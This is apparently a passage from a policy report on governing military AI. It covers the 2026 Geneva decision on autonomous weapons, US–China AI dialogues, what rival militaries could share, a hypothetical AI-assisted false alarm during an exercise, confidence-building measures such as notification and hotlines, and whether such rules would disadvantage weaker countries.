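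The most recent decision concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to develop an international instrument on these weapons over the next two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the decision does not settle whether the instrument will be binding, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate", according to the conference president, Julien Thöni, in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thöni expects the work to separate weapons that the laws of war already forbid from those that countries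 can regulate.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block the result in 2028. Some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention. Campaigners took that route to get treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Five of Russia's neighbours have since left the landmine treaty because they fear an attack. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be stricter and take less time to write, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would stay out.

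| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First REAIM text, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Second REAIM text, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Statement on nuclear use, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Opposed | Did not oppose |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, December 2025 | Opposed | Did not support |
| Third REAIM text, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
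| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |

### What the US–China talks have produced

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They held no second round in 2024 or 2025. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report. Officials discussed AI again in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those exchanges as candid and constructive, which are common terms in diplomatic statements.

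The September summit formally set up the dialogue and produced the plan for an AI incident channel. The Associated Press reported on ABC News in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the Chinese statement gave few details about it. The dialogue, the incident channel and the memorandum do not limit any weapons.

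The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference would matter in an emergency if American officials thought the channel was for the most advanced models while Chinese officials thought it covered any AI system, including a drone.

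In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

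Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If the Chinese government understands it the same way, the agreement extends the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to war in general. Bessent described the agreement in a television interview and cited no written text, so it is best treated as a political understanding.

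The agreement is also vague, because governments could endorse Bessent's sentence while disagreeing about how much human involvement it requires. Suppose a commander launches 500 drones in the morning and lets them choose targets all day. A person started the operation, but nobody approved the individual attacks. One government might accept this, while another might require a person to approve each target, or at least to watch each attack and be able to stop it.

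### What armed forces could share

Definitions are the easiest standard for rivals to share, because they can agree on terms without revealing anything about their weapons. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019 and published three reports on terminology. Scholars and retired officers can agree on what "human control" means without committing their governments.

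| Subject | What rivals could share | What they would keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Meanings of "autonomous", "human control" and "malfunction" | Which of their weapons fit each definition |
| Tests | The steps of a trial and the range of conditions | Scores, and the conditions in which a system fails |
| Legal review | The questions, who answers them and who can refuse a weapon | The ruling on a particular weapon |
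| Incidents | The time, the forces that moved and how the event ended | The fault in the sensor or software |

A test procedure is usually safe to share, but its results are not. An army could publish that it tests target recognition 1,000 times by day, at night and with jammed signals. If it also published that accuracy falls from 95% to 60% in fog, its enemies would attack in fog. Even a procedure could reveal too much if it included a particular type of decoy, because a rival would learn that the army knew about that decoy. Shared procedures would therefore have to be fairly general.

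A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would break international law. China is a party, and although the United States is not, it reviews new weapons under its own rules. The protocol doesn't require anyone to publish the results, and few governments do. Governments could still compare their methods, including how to review a weapon whose behaviour changes with each software update.

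Verification is the weak point, as Guo said. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person must approve a launch, and a software update could remove that requirement in minutes. Military standards will therefore work best where a country benefits from following them even if its rival cheats. Thorough testing is one example, since no army wants a weapon that attacks its own soldiers, while a promise to leave out a useful ability is much more likely to break down.

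The same reasoning shows where armed forces could put research ahead of deployment. A country under daily drone attack will not wait a year to test a better defence, and it would be odd to ask it to. But a government with a working nuclear warning system loses little by waiting to add AI, while a mistake could be catastrophic. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Sun suggests that the two countries identify the specific risks in each step of these systems, so that they could restrict AI in some steps and accept it in others.

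### An exercise that looks like an attack

Suppose a country's air-defence command uses AI to combine radar data, satellite images and intercepted radio signals. At 2 a.m., a neighbour begins its largest military exercise in ten years. Sixty aircraft take off, missile launchers leave their bases, and crews practise radio silence. The AI system was trained on smaller exercises that looked less like the start of a war, and it estimates an 85% chance of an attack.

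The command has 15 minutes to protect its aircraft. Officers take four minutes to check the radar and four more to reach the defence minister, who then has seven minutes to decide. The minister orders the aircraft to scatter and crews to load missiles. The neighbour's own AI system detects these movements and reports that an attack is coming. Although people have made every decision, both countries are preparing for war by 2.30.

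Human control is therefore not enough when people depend on a system's mistaken estimate and have little time to question it, though it can still help. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. The minister in this case has no such clue. Xiao and colleagues warn that more autonomous systems may make it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack.

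Three *confidence-building measures*, steps short of arms control that make rivals less likely to misread each other, could have changed that night.

**Prior notification** would have helped most, because it gives officers information before the 15 minutes begin. Under the Vienna Document, European and other states promise 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops. If the neighbour had announced an exercise with 60 aircraft, with its dates and area, officers could have checked whether the radar matched the announcement or showed something different, such as 140 aircraft near the border.

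Advance notice of a launch or exercise may not reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. Governments can also give false notice. Russia said its troops in Belarus in early 2022 were there for an exercise, and some of them then invaded Ukraine. An AI system should therefore not lower its estimate of the risk of attack just because an exercise is scheduled.

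A hotline could have helped during the minister's seven minutes. The neighbour's assurance that it was only an exercise would not be enough, because an attacker would say the same thing. The minister should therefore ask for something an attacker would not want to do, such as turning the leading aircraft back from the border. If the aircraft turned back within two minutes, the minister would have good reason to wait.

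The hotline works only if somebody answers, and an unanswered call might be taken as confirmation. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Whoever answers also has to know about the exercise. A channel between technology officials might work for an incident involving a dangerous chatbot but be useless for a question about aircraft at 2 a.m. The planned US–China incident channel and the memorandum on military communications would need to connect the same duty officers, or at least let one office transfer calls to the other.

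**A shared incident definition** would have helped more afterwards than on the night itself. Governments could define a military AI incident as an error in an AI-supported system that leads armed forces to change their readiness. The first country would then have to tell its neighbour, perhaps within a day, that it had misread the exercise and was checking the system, but it wouldn't have to explain that radio silence had confused the software. Without the definition, it might report nothing because nobody was hurt, and the neighbour might keep believing that it had narrowly escaped an attack. Both countries would keep using systems that could make the same mistake at the next exercise.

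Xiao quotes the American researcher Melanie Sisson as saying there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. This uncertainty matters less for these three measures than for most rules, because they cost little and leave each country's weapons unchanged, so a government would have good reason to adopt them even if it thought the danger was small.

### Whether the rules would keep weaker countries weak

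Governments with little military AI may suspect that the leading powers want to make rules as soon as they have secured their own advantage. Zhao Weibin, a researcher at the Xiangshan Forum's secretariat, said that discriminatory and exclusive rules must never replace generally accepted ones. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. Its parties accepted that five countries had nuclear weapons and that the rest would not acquire them. The five promised to pursue disarmament, but more than half a century later they all still have nuclear weapons.

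Cheap autonomous weapons could also help a weaker army against a stronger one. Lauber told the forum that low-cost drones were changing warfare. A ban on drones that keep attacking when their radio link is jammed might hurt a small country more than a large neighbour with plenty of aircraft and artillery. Small countries near Russia used a similar argument when they left the landmine treaty.

The voting record suggests that most weaker countries do not think rules on military AI would keep them weak. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and most of them do not make the most advanced ones. The opposition came from large arms producers. In the vote on nuclear command, none of the 118 countries in favour had nuclear weapons.

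These countries have good reason to ask, because they are the most likely victims of accidents. They have fewer radars and satellites to check an alarm, and they often buy systems that foreign companies trained on other terrain and aircraft. Many of the wars in which armies test new weapons also take place on their territory. In 1988, an American cruiser with one of the most advanced air-defence systems of its time shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

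The accident argument justifies some rules better than others. It gives a weak country reason to want limits on how strong countries use their weapons, but no reason to give up its own. It best supports notification, incident reports and human approval of attacks, because the countries with the largest forces would have the most to announce and report. Limits on the capability of military systems would do more to preserve the gap between strong and weak countries, especially if systems already in service were exempt. Required tests fall in between, since a small army may be unable to afford 1,000 trials. Richer countries could lend test ranges and evaluators, but the small army would probably hesitate to show them how its weapons fail.

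Sun told Chen and Chen, in *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector must be restricted*, that developing countries' participation in AI governance depends on the major powers' active engagement, and that tension between China and the US makes cooperation difficult. But smaller countries can warn their neighbours about military exercises without waiting for either power. India and Pakistan, for example, have had an agreement since 1991 to give each other advance notice of large exercises.
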